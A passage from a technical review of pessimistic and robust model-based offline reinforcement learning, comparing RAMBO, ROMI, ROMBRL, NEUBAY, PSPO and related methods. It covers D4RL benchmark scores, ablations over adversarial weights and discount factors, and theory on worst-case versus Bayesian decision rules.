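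Each method was run with three seeds, and the confidence intervals come from bootstrapping, which resamples the results many times to see how much the average varies. If Herremans and colleagues resampled whole training runs, a resample consists of the worst run three times over with probability 1/27, or 3.7%. This is more than 2.5%, so a 95% interval based on percentiles stretches from the worst run to the best. The true median of all possible runs lies outside the range of three runs a quarter of the time, so the intervals are less reliable than the 95% label suggests. However, Herremans and colleagues deliberately reported plain averages, because the common alternative discards the worst runs and would make a method designed to avoid bad outcomes look better than it is.

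The RMBPO paper does not compare the method directly with other robust methods. It reports only that RMBPO's results often fall between those of ordinary algorithms and those of RARL, an earlier method in which an adversary disturbs the simulator itself during training.

Tests like these approximate the move from a simulator to a physical robot, whose mass and friction never quite match the simulated ones. Herremans and colleagues report no tests on physical robots or camera images, and neither do the RAMBO, ROMI and ROMBRL papers. Their policies receive a short list of numbers, eleven for Hopper and a few dozen for the tokamak. Rigter and colleagues proposed extending RAMBO to images as future work.

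### Robustness to change and model exploitation

Performing well in an altered environment is mainly evidence that a policy is robust to environmental changes, rather than that the method prevents model exploitation. Model exploitation arises from differences between the learned model and the environment that produced the data, while the altered tests change the environment itself.

A test in an altered environment cannot by itself distinguish a fragile policy from one that exploits errors in the learned model. Suppose a fragile policy has a value of 90 in both the model and the original environment, but 40 in the altered one. A policy that exploits the model's errors has a value of 90 in the model and 40 in both environments. Both policies score 40 in the altered environment. EDAC may be an example of fragility, since it has no learned model to exploit and scores 93.0 in the unchanged environment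 and 68.3 with noise, although those two scores come from different training runs.

RMBPO's results are the clearest example of robustness that has no bearing on the exploitation of model errors in offline training, because its agent keeps collecting new data. Herremans and colleagues make the same distinction. They describe RAMBO as protecting against situations missing from a fixed dataset, and RMBPO as protecting against changes in the environment.

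The two aims overlap. Noise or a heavier torso can push a robot into postures that the dataset never recorded, where the policy's behaviour depends on how the learned model extrapolated. If the policy relied on an overoptimistic extrapolation, the robot may fall. But these errors can be large, and while an optimiser searches for them systematically, a test that changes every transition by a few per cent finds them only by chance.

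A high score in the unchanged environment is more relevant but still indirect evidence. It rules out severe exploitation by that policy. A low score can result from exploitation, too much pessimism or failed training. The benchmark tables in these papers contain only the real return, which is not enough to tell these causes apart. Researchers could also report each policy's value in the maximum-likelihood model and its estimated worst-case value, using the same discounting for all three. A maximum-likelihood value far above the real return would indicate exploitation, and a worst-case value far below the real return would indicate excessive pessimism. A worst-case value above the real return would mean that the lower bound had failed.

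## Experiments that vary the degree of pessimism

An algorithm's benchmark score depends on its networks, training time and tuning as well as its pessimism, so changing only the pessimism gives a more direct measure of its benefits and drawbacks. Rigter and colleagues ran RAMBO without its adversarial updates, so that the model learned only to fit the data. The locomotion total fell from 826.2 to 694.4, and the AntMaze total from 67.0 to 45.8.

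These drops overstate what the adversary contributes. The score of 826.2 uses the best of three settings on each dataset. On four locomotion datasets, the best setting had an adversarial weight λ of zero, so the full algorithm had no adversary there either. On the other eight, the full algorithm's score is the highest of three averages, while the version without an adversary has a single average. A fairer test keeps the imagined runs at five steps and changes only λ. The table gives the average score for each setting, with the standard deviation across five seeds in brackets.

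| Dataset | λ = 0.0003, two steps | λ = 0.0003, five steps | λ = 0, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah random | 34.5 (3.7) | 38.2 (3.9) | 40.0 (2.3) |
| HalfCheetah medium | 72.5 (4.4) | 77.6 (1.5) | 75.5 (6.0) |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 65.4 (3.7) | 68.9 (2.3) | 64.7 (3.2) |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 78.1 (6.6) | 93.7 (10.5) | 92.9 (11.9) |
| Hopper random | 21.6 (8.0) | 21.3 (9.2) | 15.1 (9.4) |
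| Hopper medium | diverged | 92.8 (6.0) | 47.5 (36.0) |
| Hopper medium-replay | 96.6 (7.0) | 93.5 (10.3) | 36.7 (9.5) |
| Hopper medium-expert | 36.4 (16.7) | 83.3 (9.1) | 77.6 (14.3) |
| Walker2D random | diverged | 0.2 (0.5) | 11.5 (10.5) |
| Walker2D medium | 82.2 (11.4) | 76.8 (4.8) | 86.9 (2.7) |
| Walker2D medium-replay | 6.7 (2.5) | 62.1 (33.5) | 85.0 (15.0) |
| Walker2D medium-expert | 68.3 (20.6) | 31.7 (49.8) | 50.8 (57.8) |

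With five-step runs, the total is 740.1 with the adversary and 684.2 without it. The difference of 56 points has a standard error of about 44, so the totals alone are weak evidence that the adversary helps. The results for the three robots are very different. Hopper gains 114 points (standard error about 20), nearly all from the medium and medium-replay data. HalfCheetah gains 5 points, which is within the noise, and Walker2D loses 63 (standard error about 38).

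Choosing the better of the two weights on each dataset would give a total of 805.3. That is 65 points more than always using the adversary, which in turn scores 56 points more than never using it. Some of the 65 points is selection bias, and an agent with only a dataset would have to guess which weight is better.

With five-step runs, the adversary lowered the AntMaze total from 45.8 to 35.0. In the published comparison, the total was 67.0 with the adversary and 45.8 without it. The whole difference comes from the smallest maze, where the adversary raised the success rate from 3.8% to 25.0%. On one of the medium-sized mazes, it lowered the rate from 23.2% to 1.6%.

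The effect of a given weight also depends on the length of the imagined runs. At λ = 0.0003, training on Hopper's medium data diverged with two-step runs but reached a score of 92.8 with five-step runs. According to *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), earlier model-based methods typically need both the weight and the run length tuned to perform well.

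### Raising the adversarial weight

Qiao and colleagues tested RAMBO with weights of 0, 0.0003, 0.005, 0.05 and 0.1 on nine D4RL datasets. The three smallest weights gave nearly the same value estimates and the same scores. At 0.05 and 0.1, the value estimates became very negative and the scores collapsed. None of the tested weights produced moderate pessimism, but a usable range may exist between 0.005 and 0.05.

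Exploding gradients were less common than collapsing values. At λ = 0.05, the gradient of the adversarial loss exploded on two datasets, Hopper's medium-replay and medium-expert data. At λ = 0.1, it exploded on seven of the nine datasets. On HalfCheetah's medium-expert data, the values diverged at 0.05, but the gradient exploded only at 0.1. Limiting the size of the gradient might therefore stop the explosions without preventing the collapse in values.

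RAMBO can also be unstable at its published settings. *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2025) reports erratic learning curves for it on two medium-expert datasets. The adversary may not be the only cause, because the scores in the table for Walker2D's medium-expert data vary widely between seeds both with and without the adversary.

### Why values can fall without limit

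A weight of 0.1 can have a tiny effect at some state-action pairs and a ruinous one at others, because RAMBO's loss lets the model diverge much further at pairs that are rare in the data. For a pair that is equally common under the policy and in the data, the small-λ formula gives a divergence of about 0.005 nats with RAMBO's normalised values, which lowers the value by a tenth of a standard deviation. For a pair that is a hundred times as common under the policy as in the data, the formula gives 50 nats. The formula is not accurate for changes that large, but it shows how quickly the limit on divergence loosens as pairs become rarer in the data. For a pair that is absent from the data, the loss does not limit the divergence at all.

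Outside the dataset, the model's predictions can therefore keep getting more pessimistic until training stops, rather than settling at a particular level. The speed of this change depends on λ and the learning rate. This fits the observation by Rigter and colleagues that a very small λ has no effect because the model changes too slowly.

The fall can then reinforce itself. When the policy tries an unrecorded action in the model, the adversarial update lowers the predicted reward or moves the next state to one that the critic rates lower. The critic trains on that transition and lowers its estimates, which also lowers other estimates that depend on them. RAMBO's model predicts the reward with a Gaussian distribution, whose mean has no lower bound. If the predicted reward falls by 1 at every step, the value falls by 100 at γ = 0.99. Because one network makes all the predictions, large changes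 to predictions outside the data can also make its predictions on the data less accurate.

Qiao and colleagues also attribute the excess pessimism to a mismatch between the state-action pairs where the set constrains the model and those the policy visits. RMBPO, by contrast, applies its KL penalty at the pairs the policy visits, whether or not they are in the data. Herremans and colleagues used a weight of 0.3 on the inverted pendulum, far above the level at which RAMBO collapsed, but the two weights multiply values on different scales, so this comparison is only suggestive.

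### Retreat to recorded behaviour

If the model predicts bad outcomes for every unrecorded action, the best policy in the model uses recorded ones. Rigter and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which actions range from −1 to 1 but the data cover only −0.3 to 0.3. Without pessimism, the agent chose an action near 1, where the model had extrapolated a good outcome. After 15 iterations of RAMBO with λ = 0.03, it chose about 0.3, the best action in the data. This is the intended effect if the unrecorded actions are bad, but the agent would also have rejected a better unrecorded action.

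How much an agent loses by falling back on imitation depends on how good the recorded behaviour is. In the same paper's benchmark comparison, plain imitation scored 111.9 on Hopper's medium-expert data, 29.0 on its medium data and 1.6 on Walker2D's random data. An agent that fell back on imitation would lose little in the first case and almost everything in the last. RAMBO's scores on Walker2D's random data, 0.2 with the adversary and 11.5 without, are consistent with this explanation but don't confirm it, because training on this dataset was unstable at both weights. The experiments also don't measure how close the policy comes to the recorded actions as λ increases. Once the values diverge, the policy may fail without imitating anything.

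ARMOR falls back on a reference policy instead of the recorded behaviour. Bhardwaj and colleagues varied β, one of the two weights that control ARMOR's pessimism, on 14 datasets from the locomotion robots and a simulated robotic hand. The reference policy imitated an expert whose actions were largely missing from the data. Over a range of β, ARMOR at least roughly matched the reference policy on all 14 datasets and clearly outperformed it on five.

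The learned policy counted as "no worse" than the reference if their confidence intervals overlapped, which is more likely when results are noisy. The learned policy also consisted of the reference plus a learned correction, so it could match the reference with a correction of zero. Even so, the experiment suggests that excess pessimism does much less harm when there is a good fallback. The reference was better than the policy ARMOR learned without it on 12 of the 14 datasets.

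### Two findings about a weight of 0.0003

Rigter and colleagues found that an adversary weight of 0.0003 made a large difference on Hopper, while Qiao and colleagues found that it made almost none on any dataset. Their results agree on much of the data. On HalfCheetah's medium-expert data, which Qiao and colleagues use as their main example, Rigter and colleagues' runs scored 93.7 with the adversary and 92.9 without it. The results differ most clearly on Hopper's medium and medium-replay data, where Rigter and colleagues' runs scored 45 and 57 points lower without the adversary.

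Different policies can have similar value estimates. For each setting, Rigter and colleagues report the sum of the average Q-value at the end of training and its variance over the last 100 iterations. On Hopper's medium data, this index was 300 with the adversary and 314 without it. On the medium-replay data, it was 309 with the adversary and 263 without it. These differences are small, but the scores differed greatly. The small differences in the index could explain why Qiao and colleagues saw little change in the value estimates, but not why the scores were also similar.

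Training length may explain part of that. The original runs made two million adversarial updates to the model, in 2,000 rounds of 1,000. The later runs lasted one million steps and used different code. If pessimism outside the data builds up with each update, a weak adversary could have an effect only in the longer runs.

The code may also matter. RAMBO scored 95.2 and 77.2 on the two disputed datasets in the later paper's benchmark. If the adversary contributed almost nothing to those scores, something else in the new code must have prevented the failures seen in the original runs. Both papers' results could then be correct for their own implementations. Running one implementation for both lengths of time, with and without the adversary, would show whether the disagreement comes from the code or the length of the runs.

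### Varying the size of the set

ROMI uses a neighbourhood size ξ instead of an adversarial weight. Qiao and colleagues tested sizes of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 on the medium-expert data for HalfCheetah and Walker2D. They saw no severe underestimation or exploding gradients on either dataset, even at 10. On HalfCheetah, the value estimates fell steadily as ξ grew, so ξ controlled the degree of pessimism in a way that RAMBO's weight did not.

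ROMI's design explains much of this stability. Its loss has a target, unlike RAMBO's adversarial term, and it affects the model only through the weights on recorded transitions, which must stay between 0.5 and 2. One transition can therefore count at most four times as much as another, however large ξ is. This limit protects against collapse, but it also means that a thousandfold increase in ξ makes the agent far less than a thousand times as pessimistic. The researchers never chose a size of 10 in their benchmark runs.

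The reweighting also keeps the model accurate. When Qiao and colleagues trained the model on the value target alone, its predictions over several steps got worse and the policies scored lower on both datasets tested, the medium-replay data for HalfCheetah and Hopper. The number of nearby states sampled for the target had little effect on the scores. The average over six datasets was 98.5 with 10 samples, 99.2 with 20 and 99.1 with 30.

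Chen and colleagues trained ROMBRL policies on Hopper's medium-replay data with KL radii of 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 nats, then tested them with noise of 5%, 10% and 20% on the state changes. A small radius was enough at 5% noise, but at 20% a radius of 1 gave worse results, and radii of 20 or 50 restored performance.

This supports a larger set when the environment will change more. It gives little evidence of how much pessimism lowers performance in the original environment, because every test included noise. RAMBO's adversary also helped most on Hopper, so the same radii might do more harm on other robots. A radius of 50 nats lets a Gaussian model shift one predicted coordinate by ten standard deviations. Policies may still work at this radius because the standard deviations are tiny in a nearly deterministic simulator, or because the search does not find the worst model in the set.

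### How the adversary is updated

On the Walker2D medium dataset, Chen and colleagues compared three ways of training against an adversarial model. Alternating updates with a fixed multiplier, as in RAMBO, gave the lowest return. Adding the policy-gradient term that accounts for the model's response raised the return only slightly. The full ROMBRL rule, which also learns the multiplier and accounts for the multiplier's response, gave a much higher return.

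The researchers conclude that the policy update must account for how the limit on the model will respond. However, the full rule differs from the second by both learning the multiplier and changing the policy gradient. Learning the multiplier alone could account for most of the improvement, because it keeps the model near a set radius. That would fit the theory, in which the extra gradient term vanishes once the model reaches its exact worst case. A fourth version, with alternating updates and a learned multiplier, would show which change matters.

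ROMBRL's performance also depends on the learning rates of the policy and the model. On Hopper's medium-replay data with 5% noise, its score collapsed to about 3.3 when both rates were 0.01, but it did well when the policy's rate was lowered to 0.0001. Chen and colleagues found high scores only where the model learned much faster than the policy, as their convergence argument requires. However, 0.01 is a high learning rate for a policy network, so this collapse may not be due to the ratio between the two rates.

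Herremans and colleagues trained RMBPO's adversarial network at a tenth of the learning rate of its ordinary model, which made returns vary much less during training.

They also found that giving the adversary more weight consistently moved Hopper's predicted motion further from the ordinary model's predictions. The largest changes make the robot harder to control, which is good evidence that the adversary does more than add random error, although the researchers say that confirming this will take more work.

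### Why Walker2D and Hopper may differ

Three methods ended up with less pessimism on Walker2D than on Hopper. RAMBO did best with no adversary on three of the four Walker2D datasets, but on none of the Hopper ones. For ROMI, Qiao and colleagues chose the smallest neighbourhood, 0.01, on all four D4RL Walker2D datasets, and 1 on three of the four Hopper datasets. RMBPO's weight was 0.001 for Walker2D and 0.004 for Hopper. These choices rest on few runs, and RMBPO's weights depend on the scale of the rewards, but the agreement between the three methods suggests that the difference is real.

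Unstable training may be part of the reason. On Walker2D's medium data, Rigter and colleagues' instability index rose from 339 without the adversary to 2,124 with it. On the medium-replay data, it rose from 259 to 4.3 million, so the adversary seems to have disrupted training that was otherwise stable there. The adversary can't be the only cause of instability, because on the random and medium-expert data the index was in the billions without it and in the tens or hundreds of millions with it.

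ROMBRL's results suggest that considerable pessimism can work on Walker2D if the algorithm enforces a limit on it. With its usual radius of 10 nats and 5% noise in the test, ROMBRL scored 79.4 on the medium data, 90.5 on medium-replay and 110.7 on medium-expert. RAMBO scored below 20 on both medium and medium-expert. Chen and colleagues changed several parts of the algorithm at once, but the contrast suggests that RAMBO's low scores come more from its fixed weight than from pessimism itself.

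## Methods that do not take the worst case, and how they compare

An agent that maximises its worst-case value plans for the least favourable model in its set, however unlikely that model is. Other methods subtract a penalty for uncertainty or average over plausible models, and some of them now score as well on benchmarks as the best adversarial methods. Whether to optimise for the worst case depends partly on how one judges a decision rule and partly on what the data contain.

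### Which standard favours pessimism

The minimax standard, common in statistics, judges a rule by its largest shortfall over all environments. Xiao and colleagues proved in 2021 that this standard gives no reason to prefer pessimism in bandits, which are problems with a single state. They studied rules that score each action by its estimated value plus or minus a multiple of its uncertainty, and showed that optimistic, neutral and pessimistic versions are all minimax optimal up to constant factors.

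The largest shortfall comes from actions with few samples, which may be either better or worse than they look. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two actions worth 1 and 0. Each observed reward has noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the dataset contains the worse action only once. An agent that picks the higher average chooses the worse action about 16% of the time, even if it has seen the better one a million times. Their pessimistic rule first subtracts

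√( 2 ln(4A/α) / N_a )

from each average, where A is the number of actions, N_a is how often action a occurs and α is the allowed probability of failure. At α = 5%, an action seen once loses 3.2, and the agent almost never chooses it by mistake.

Now suppose the rare action is worth 3. The pessimistic agent wrongly rejects it about 88% of the time, losing 2 each time. The neutral agent wrongly rejects it only about 2% of the time.

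To distinguish between the rules, Xiao and colleagues proposed a weighted standard, in which a shortfall counts for more if the value of the best action was easy to estimate. Pessimism does well by this standard because its shortfall is at most twice the amount subtracted from the best action's estimated value. This bound depends on how often the data contain that action, not on how rare the others are. Pessimism therefore suits an agent whose data probably include good behaviour.

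### Testing an uncertain action

A worst-case agent also has little reason to find out which model is true. Suppose a policy must act 100 times. Action A gives a reward of 0.5 each time. Action B never occurs in the data, and its reward is either 1 every time or 0 every time.

| Policy | Total if B pays 1 | Total if B pays 0 | Average if both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 50 | 50 | 50 |
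| Always B | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Try B once, then keep the better action | 100 | 49.5 | 74.75 |

Under the worst-case rule, the agent chooses "always A", because 50 is more than 49.5. It gives up an average gain of 24.75 to avoid a possible loss of 0.5. On average, the test is worthwhile if the chance that B gives a reward of 1 is above about 1%. This is still offline learning, since the agent works out the whole policy, including the test, in advance.

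The advantage depends on losing little if the test fails. If B might instead break the robot and end the run with nothing, trying it once at equal odds gives 50 on average, which is no better than A and riskier.

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Conservatism*, build on this advantage. Their agent maximises its average value over the posterior distribution of models:

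max_π E_{P′∼posterior}[ J_P′(π) ].

Some methods treat the identity of the true model as a hidden part of the state that stays fixed throughout an episode. The best policy then depends on the agent's history, because past outcomes are evidence about the model.

One test of the idea used a bandit with two actions, from which the agent chose 100 times. The data contained only one of the actions, which succeeded half the time. An agent with a heavy uncertainty penalty always took this recorded action, while the Bayesian agent briefly tried the other one. The Bayesian agent did slightly worse than the penalized agent when the unrecorded action succeeded less than half the time, and clearly better when it succeeded more often.

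Ni and colleagues also prove a theorem meant to show that the Bayesian policy can outperform the worst-case policy by a definite margin, but the bound is uninformative in their own construction. It grows with the worst-case policy's coverage coefficient, which is zero by their definition because the two bandits they compare do not differ on the action that policy takes. The table above shows that a Bayesian policy can do much better than the worst-case policy, but also that the worst-case policy does better if B's reward is 0.

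### Penalties based on counts

In finite environments, an agent can be pessimistic without searching for a bad model. The method VI-LCB, short for value iteration with lower confidence bounds, repeats the update

Q(s, a) ← max{ R(s, a) + γ E_{s′∼P̂}[V(s′)] − b(s, a), 0 },

where V(s) is the largest Q(s, a) in state s. The penalty b is, apart from a cap and a tiny constant, the larger of

√( cL · Var_P̂[V] / N(s, a) ) and 2cL / ( (1 − γ) N(s, a) ),

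where c is a constant and L a logarithm that depends on the sample size and the allowed failure probability.

Apart from a factor of γ, the first expression matches the approximate loss of value over a small KL set, √(2ε · Var_P̂[V]), if ε = cL/(2N(s, a)). With enough data, VI-LCB therefore behaves much like taking the worst case separately at each state-action pair, over a KL set whose radius shrinks as 1/N. The second expression covers pairs with very few samples. For a pair recorded only once, a KL set adds no pessimism, but VI-LCB still subtracts a large penalty.

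Chen, Chi and colleagues present a proof that VI-LCB comes within η of the optimal value once the number of independent transitions exceeds a multiple of

|S| · C / ( (1 − γ)³ η² ),

ignoring logarithms. Here C is the largest ratio between how often the optimal policy visits a pair and how often the data contain it. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can do substantially better across all environments with the same coverage.

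Uehara and Sun's bound for their maximin method in finite environments requires a number of samples proportional to |S|²|A|C/((1 − γ)⁴η²). If the constants are equal, this is |S||A|/(1 − γ) times the requirement for VI-LCB, or 400 times for 20 states, 2 actions and γ = 0.9. VI-LCB can succeed with fewer samples than there are transition probabilities, because it needs good estimates only of the average value of the next state, a single number for each state-action pair, rather than of the whole distribution.

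The method with the strongest sample-size guarantee for pessimism uses no adversarial model, but it relies on visit counts. Counts are of little use in continuous spaces, so methods for those spaces need a substitute.

### A lower discount factor as pessimism

One substitute is to plan with a lower discount factor, which requires no uncertainty estimate. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that this is equivalent to planning for the worst case over a particular set of models.

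Suppose that at every step an adversary may, with probability q, move the agent to any state it likes. It always picks the state with the lowest value, V_min. The best worst-case value then satisfies

V(s) = max_a { R(s, a) + γ(1 − q) E_{s′∼P̂}[V(s′)] + γq V_min }.

The last term is the same for every state and action, so it does not affect which action is best. The rest is ordinary planning in the fitted model with discount factor γ(1 − q).

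This set lies inside a KL ball, though it is not one itself. Each of its models gives every outcome at least 1 − q times its fitted probability, so KL(P̂ ‖ P′) is at most −ln(1 − q) at every state-action pair. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 corresponds to q = 4.0% and a radius of 0.041 nats. The resulting agent is somewhat less pessimistic than one that plans for the worst model within that radius.

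A single discount factor applies the same q to state-action pairs whether they are well recorded or absent from the data. Hu and colleagues call this form of pessimism coarse and acknowledge that it scores below the best offline methods. Lowering the factor from 0.99 to 0.95 raised SAC-N's score from 48.7 to 65.1 on HalfCheetah's medium data, and from 0.6 to 28.1 on its medium-replay data. SAC-N is itself pessimistic because it takes the lowest of several value estimates, although Hu and colleagues present these as tests without any other pessimism.

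They also built small Walker2D datasets from 50 medium-quality trajectories and varying numbers of random ones. With 100 random trajectories, a lower discount factor raised the score of TD3+BC, which keeps the policy close to recorded actions, from 2.1 to 46.6. With no random trajectories, it reduced the score from 62.0 to 52.2. A lower discount factor has its own drawback, because the agent gives less weight to distant rewards even where the model is accurate.

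### Reward penalties for uncertain transitions

MOPO and MOReL, both from 2020, and MOBILE, from 2023, keep the fitted model and lower the reward where it seems uncertain. In its basic form, the update is

Q(s, a) ← r − λU(s, a) + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′),

where U measures uncertainty and λ is the weight of the penalty. According to Ni and colleagues, MOPO bases U on the randomness that its networks predict. MOReL ends an imagined run with a large penalty as soon as its networks disagree by more than a threshold. MOBILE measures how much the networks disagree about the updated value.

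A penalty and an adversary can treat the same uncertainty differently. Suppose the networks disagree about which state an action leads to, but every state they predict has a value of 10. An adversary choosing among those states cannot lower the action's value, and MOBILE's penalty is also zero if the networks agree about the reward. A penalty on disagreement about the state itself would still lower the action's value. An adversary can also change where actions lead. If the fitted model lets a robot walk through a wall, an adversary may choose a model in which the wall blocks it, whereas a penalty only makes walking through it less rewarding.

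For small changes to the model, an agent that subtracts Var_P̂[V]/(2α) as a penalty behaves much like one facing an adversary that incurs a penalty of α for each nat of KL divergence. This follows from the expansion used earlier for small KL sets.

A penalty must be large enough to make the penalised value a lower bound. Uehara and Sun show that subtracting 1/(1 − γ) times a valid upper bound on the model's total variation error at each state-action pair is enough. At γ = 0.99, an error bound of 1% gives a penalty of 1 per step, as large as the highest possible reward. Practical methods use much weaker penalties, tuned by experiment, and no longer guarantee a lower bound.

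The more basic objection to penalties is that no valid bound on the model's error is available for a neural network. Uehara and Sun note that such penalties may be hard to construct for models without linear structure. Disagreement within an ensemble is only a proxy for the error, because it misses errors that all the networks share. Adversarial training doesn't need an error estimate, but its pessimism is no better calibrated away from the data.

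### Errors at the end of short runs

Sims and colleagues proposed in 2024 that many failures of these methods have little to do with errors in the model. Agents such as MOPO start imagined runs at recorded states and stop after a few steps. They update each state's value towards the reward plus the estimated value of the next state. Some states occur only at the end of runs, so the agent uses their values to update earlier states but never updates the values themselves. The value network can badly overrate these "edge-of-reach" states, and the error then spreads back to earlier states. Ni and colleagues describe and extend this explanation.

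Replacing the learned model with the true dynamics would not solve the problem, because a penalty for model uncertainty would fall to zero and nothing would restrain the overestimate.

Let e be the error in value at the end of a run of H steps, and δⱼ the error introduced by the jth update, counting back from the first state. The error at the start is at most

δ₀ + γδ₁ + … + γ^(H−1) δ_(H−1) + γ^H e.

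At γ = 0.99, a five-step run passes on up to 95% of e, a 64-step run 53% and a 512-step run 0.6%. This may be why MOReL can use runs of up to 500 steps despite large model errors. MOReL ends a run with a fixed penalty when it reaches an uncertain state-action pair, so it never relies on estimated values there.

Defenders of pessimism can reply that the remedy of Sims and colleagues is still pessimistic, because it takes the lowest of several value estimates and so moves the pessimism from the model to the values. An adversarial model may also help with edge-of-reach states, because it makes transitions to states with high estimated values less likely, whether or not those estimates are correct. Short runs do not always cause a collapse either, since RAMBO without its adversary still averaged 57 on the twelve locomotion datasets with five-step runs. Edge-of-reach errors are thus a second cause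 of overestimation, alongside model exploitation, and which of the two a method has prevented cannot be determined from benchmark scores alone.

### Sampling models from a posterior

The Bayesian algorithm of Uehara and Sun uses neither a penalty nor an adversary. It starts from a policy that picks actions uniformly at random. At iteration t it draws a fresh model Pₜ and updates the policy:

πₜ₊₁(a | s) ∝ πₜ(a | s) exp( h · Aₜ(s, a) ),

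where h is a step size and Aₜ(s, a) is how much better action a is than the policy's average action, according to Pₜ. Where the data are plentiful, the sampled models agree and the updates add up. Elsewhere the models disagree, so the policy cannot keep exploiting the errors of any one of them.

Given the dataset, the true model P and the new draw Pₜ have the same distribution, provided the prior is correct. The policy πₜ depends only on earlier draws. Hence

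E[ J_Pₜ(πₜ) ] = E[ J_P(πₜ) ],

so a fresh model does not overrate the policy on average. An agent that reuses one fitted model has no such protection from selection bias.

The average shortfall from the optimal policy is at most

c/(1 − γ)² · √( C̄ · ln(|𝓜|n) / n ) + 1/(1 − γ)² · √( ln|A| / T ),

up to constants. C̄ is the optimal policy's coverage coefficient averaged over environments drawn from the prior, and T is the number of iterations. The first term comes from errors in the sampled models where the optimal policy goes, and the second from improving the policy in small steps. One lemma in the printed proof leaves out the first source of error, which would let the agent learn without data, but putting it back gives the stated rate.

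This guarantee holds on average over the prior, so it is weaker than a worst-case guarantee. It is void if the prior gives positive probability to any environment whose optimal policy the data do not cover. It also applies to the best policy found during training, but the algorithm returns the last one. Because the policies have no memory, the algorithm would not find the test of action B in the earlier example, where every memoryless policy averages 50.

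### Long imagined runs and policies with memory

NEUBAY, the algorithm of Ni and colleagues, combines a posterior with memory. It trains 100 networks and weights them equally. Each imagined run starts from a recorded state and its history, and uses one network throughout. The policy is a recurrent network, which can retain information from the whole episode.

A run ends when the networks' disagreement exceeds its highest level in the dataset, or when the episode ends. In most tasks with 1,000-step episodes, a quarter of the runs lasted at least 64 steps, and in some tasks at least 512. Runs can last this long partly because the networks use layer normalisation, which rescales internal signals to a fixed size and so limits how far the predicted state can move in one step. Without layer normalisation, predictions on HalfCheetah's medium-expert data diverged after about ten steps.

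NEUBAY averaged 80.1 on the twelve D4RL locomotion datasets. The best competitor was VIPO, which penalises inconsistent value estimates and averaged 83.6. On the NeoRL locomotion data, VIPO scored 73.3 and NEUBAY scored 64.7. The gap was largest on AntMaze, where NEUBAY averaged 28.8 and LEQ, a model-based method with pessimistic value estimates, averaged 64.9. NEUBAY had the highest mean score on 7 of 33 datasets, and 3 of those leads were statistically significant.

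NEUBAY's results partly match the bandit example. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and on 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage. But on 15 medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage, it was among the best on 3 and fell short on 10. With narrow data, the networks can share large errors, and averaging over them does not help.

Ni and colleagues tuned two settings on each dataset and reported the best results, as is common for such methods. Their experiments with the algorithm's components are more informative about the choice of criterion than those results.

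- **Penalties.** Adding a small or moderate uncertainty penalty barely changed the locomotion average (79.8 and 80.4), while the largest reduced it to 57.4. On Hopper's medium data, however, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8, a gain similar to that from RAMBO's adversary on the same dataset. On the four AntMaze datasets where NEUBAY had any success, even the smallest penalty cut the average from 43.2 to 5.0.
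- **Memory.** Without memory, the locomotion average fell only from 80.1 to 75.8, and on NeoRL it rose slightly. Most of NEUBAY's locomotion performance therefore does not come from testing actions and remembering the results. The AntMaze average fell from 43.2 to 1.3. There, the agent has to learn the layout of the maze as it goes.
- **Length of runs.** Ending runs at the 90th percentile of disagreement, instead of the maximum, cut the locomotion average to 22.5, and the value estimates rose far above the real returns. This fits the edge-of-reach explanation.

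On Hopper's medium-replay dataset, NEUBAY scored 110.6 with memory and 47.2 without it. RAMBO's score on the same dataset fell by almost as much when its adversary was removed. Memory and pessimism may be alternative ways to deal with the same uncertainty on this dataset, although the two algorithms differ in many other ways.

### Reweighting the models

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, do not give their networks equal weight. Their method, PSPO, gives network i a weight proportional to exp(−βFᵢ), where

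Fᵢ = ( Q(s, a) − r − γ E_{s′∼Pᵢ}[V(s′)] )².

The weights are described as a posterior based on recorded transitions, but Fᵢ compares a network's prediction with the agent's value estimate and does not include the recorded next state. If the agent overestimates an action's value, a network that makes the same error gains weight.

Lin and colleagues call PSPO pessimism-free, and the returns it predicted were consistently higher than the real ones, so its estimates are not lower bounds. Instead of pessimism about the models, it uses a KL penalty that keeps the policy close to the one that collected the data. Removing this penalty lowered the score on all 18 datasets, by 4.7% on Hopper's medium-replay data and by 78.6% on Walker2D's expert data. Giving the networks equal weight instead of PSPO's weights lowered the score on Hopper's medium data by 68.1%.

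PSPO averaged 91.2 over the 18 datasets, compared with 88.2 for the pessimism-modulated belief method of Guo and colleagues and 68.0 for RAMBO. Lin and colleagues report that PSPO's lead over Guo's method is significant, but their p-value of about 0.029 is one-sided. The usual two-sided test gives about 0.06.

They also simulated a trader who must sell currency at randomly changing prices, using data from a policy that chose not to sell 80% of the time. PSPO scored 102.3, RAMBO 99.6, Guo's method 85.5 and MOPO 64.7. RAMBO's second place shows that worst-case training can do well in a random environment even when the recorded behaviour is poor.

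### The scores side by side

The table combines these results with those of the adversarial methods. The nine datasets are the D4RL locomotion datasets without the random ones, and the twelve include the random ones.

| Method | Treatment of uncertainty | Nine datasets | Twelve datasets | Source of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPO | Weighted models, policy kept near the data | 101.7 | 84.0 | Lin and colleagues |
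| VIPO | Penalty for inconsistent values | 100.8 | 83.6 | Ni and colleagues |
| MOBILE | Penalty for disagreement about values | 96.7 | 80.0 | Ni and colleagues |
| Pessimism-modulated belief | Second lowest of ten sampled models | 96.3 | 79.9 | Lin and colleagues |
| NEUBAY | Average over models, with memory | 96.2 | 80.1 | Ni and colleagues |
| ROMI | Worst nearby state | 95.7 | 79.5 | Qiao and colleagues |
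| ROMBRL | Worst model in a KL set | 92.8 | – | Chen, Venugopal and Schneider |
| MOPO | Penalty for predicted randomness | 85.2 | 70.3 | Ni and colleagues |
| RAMBO | Adversarial model with a fixed weight | 83.7 | 68.9 | Rigter and colleagues |

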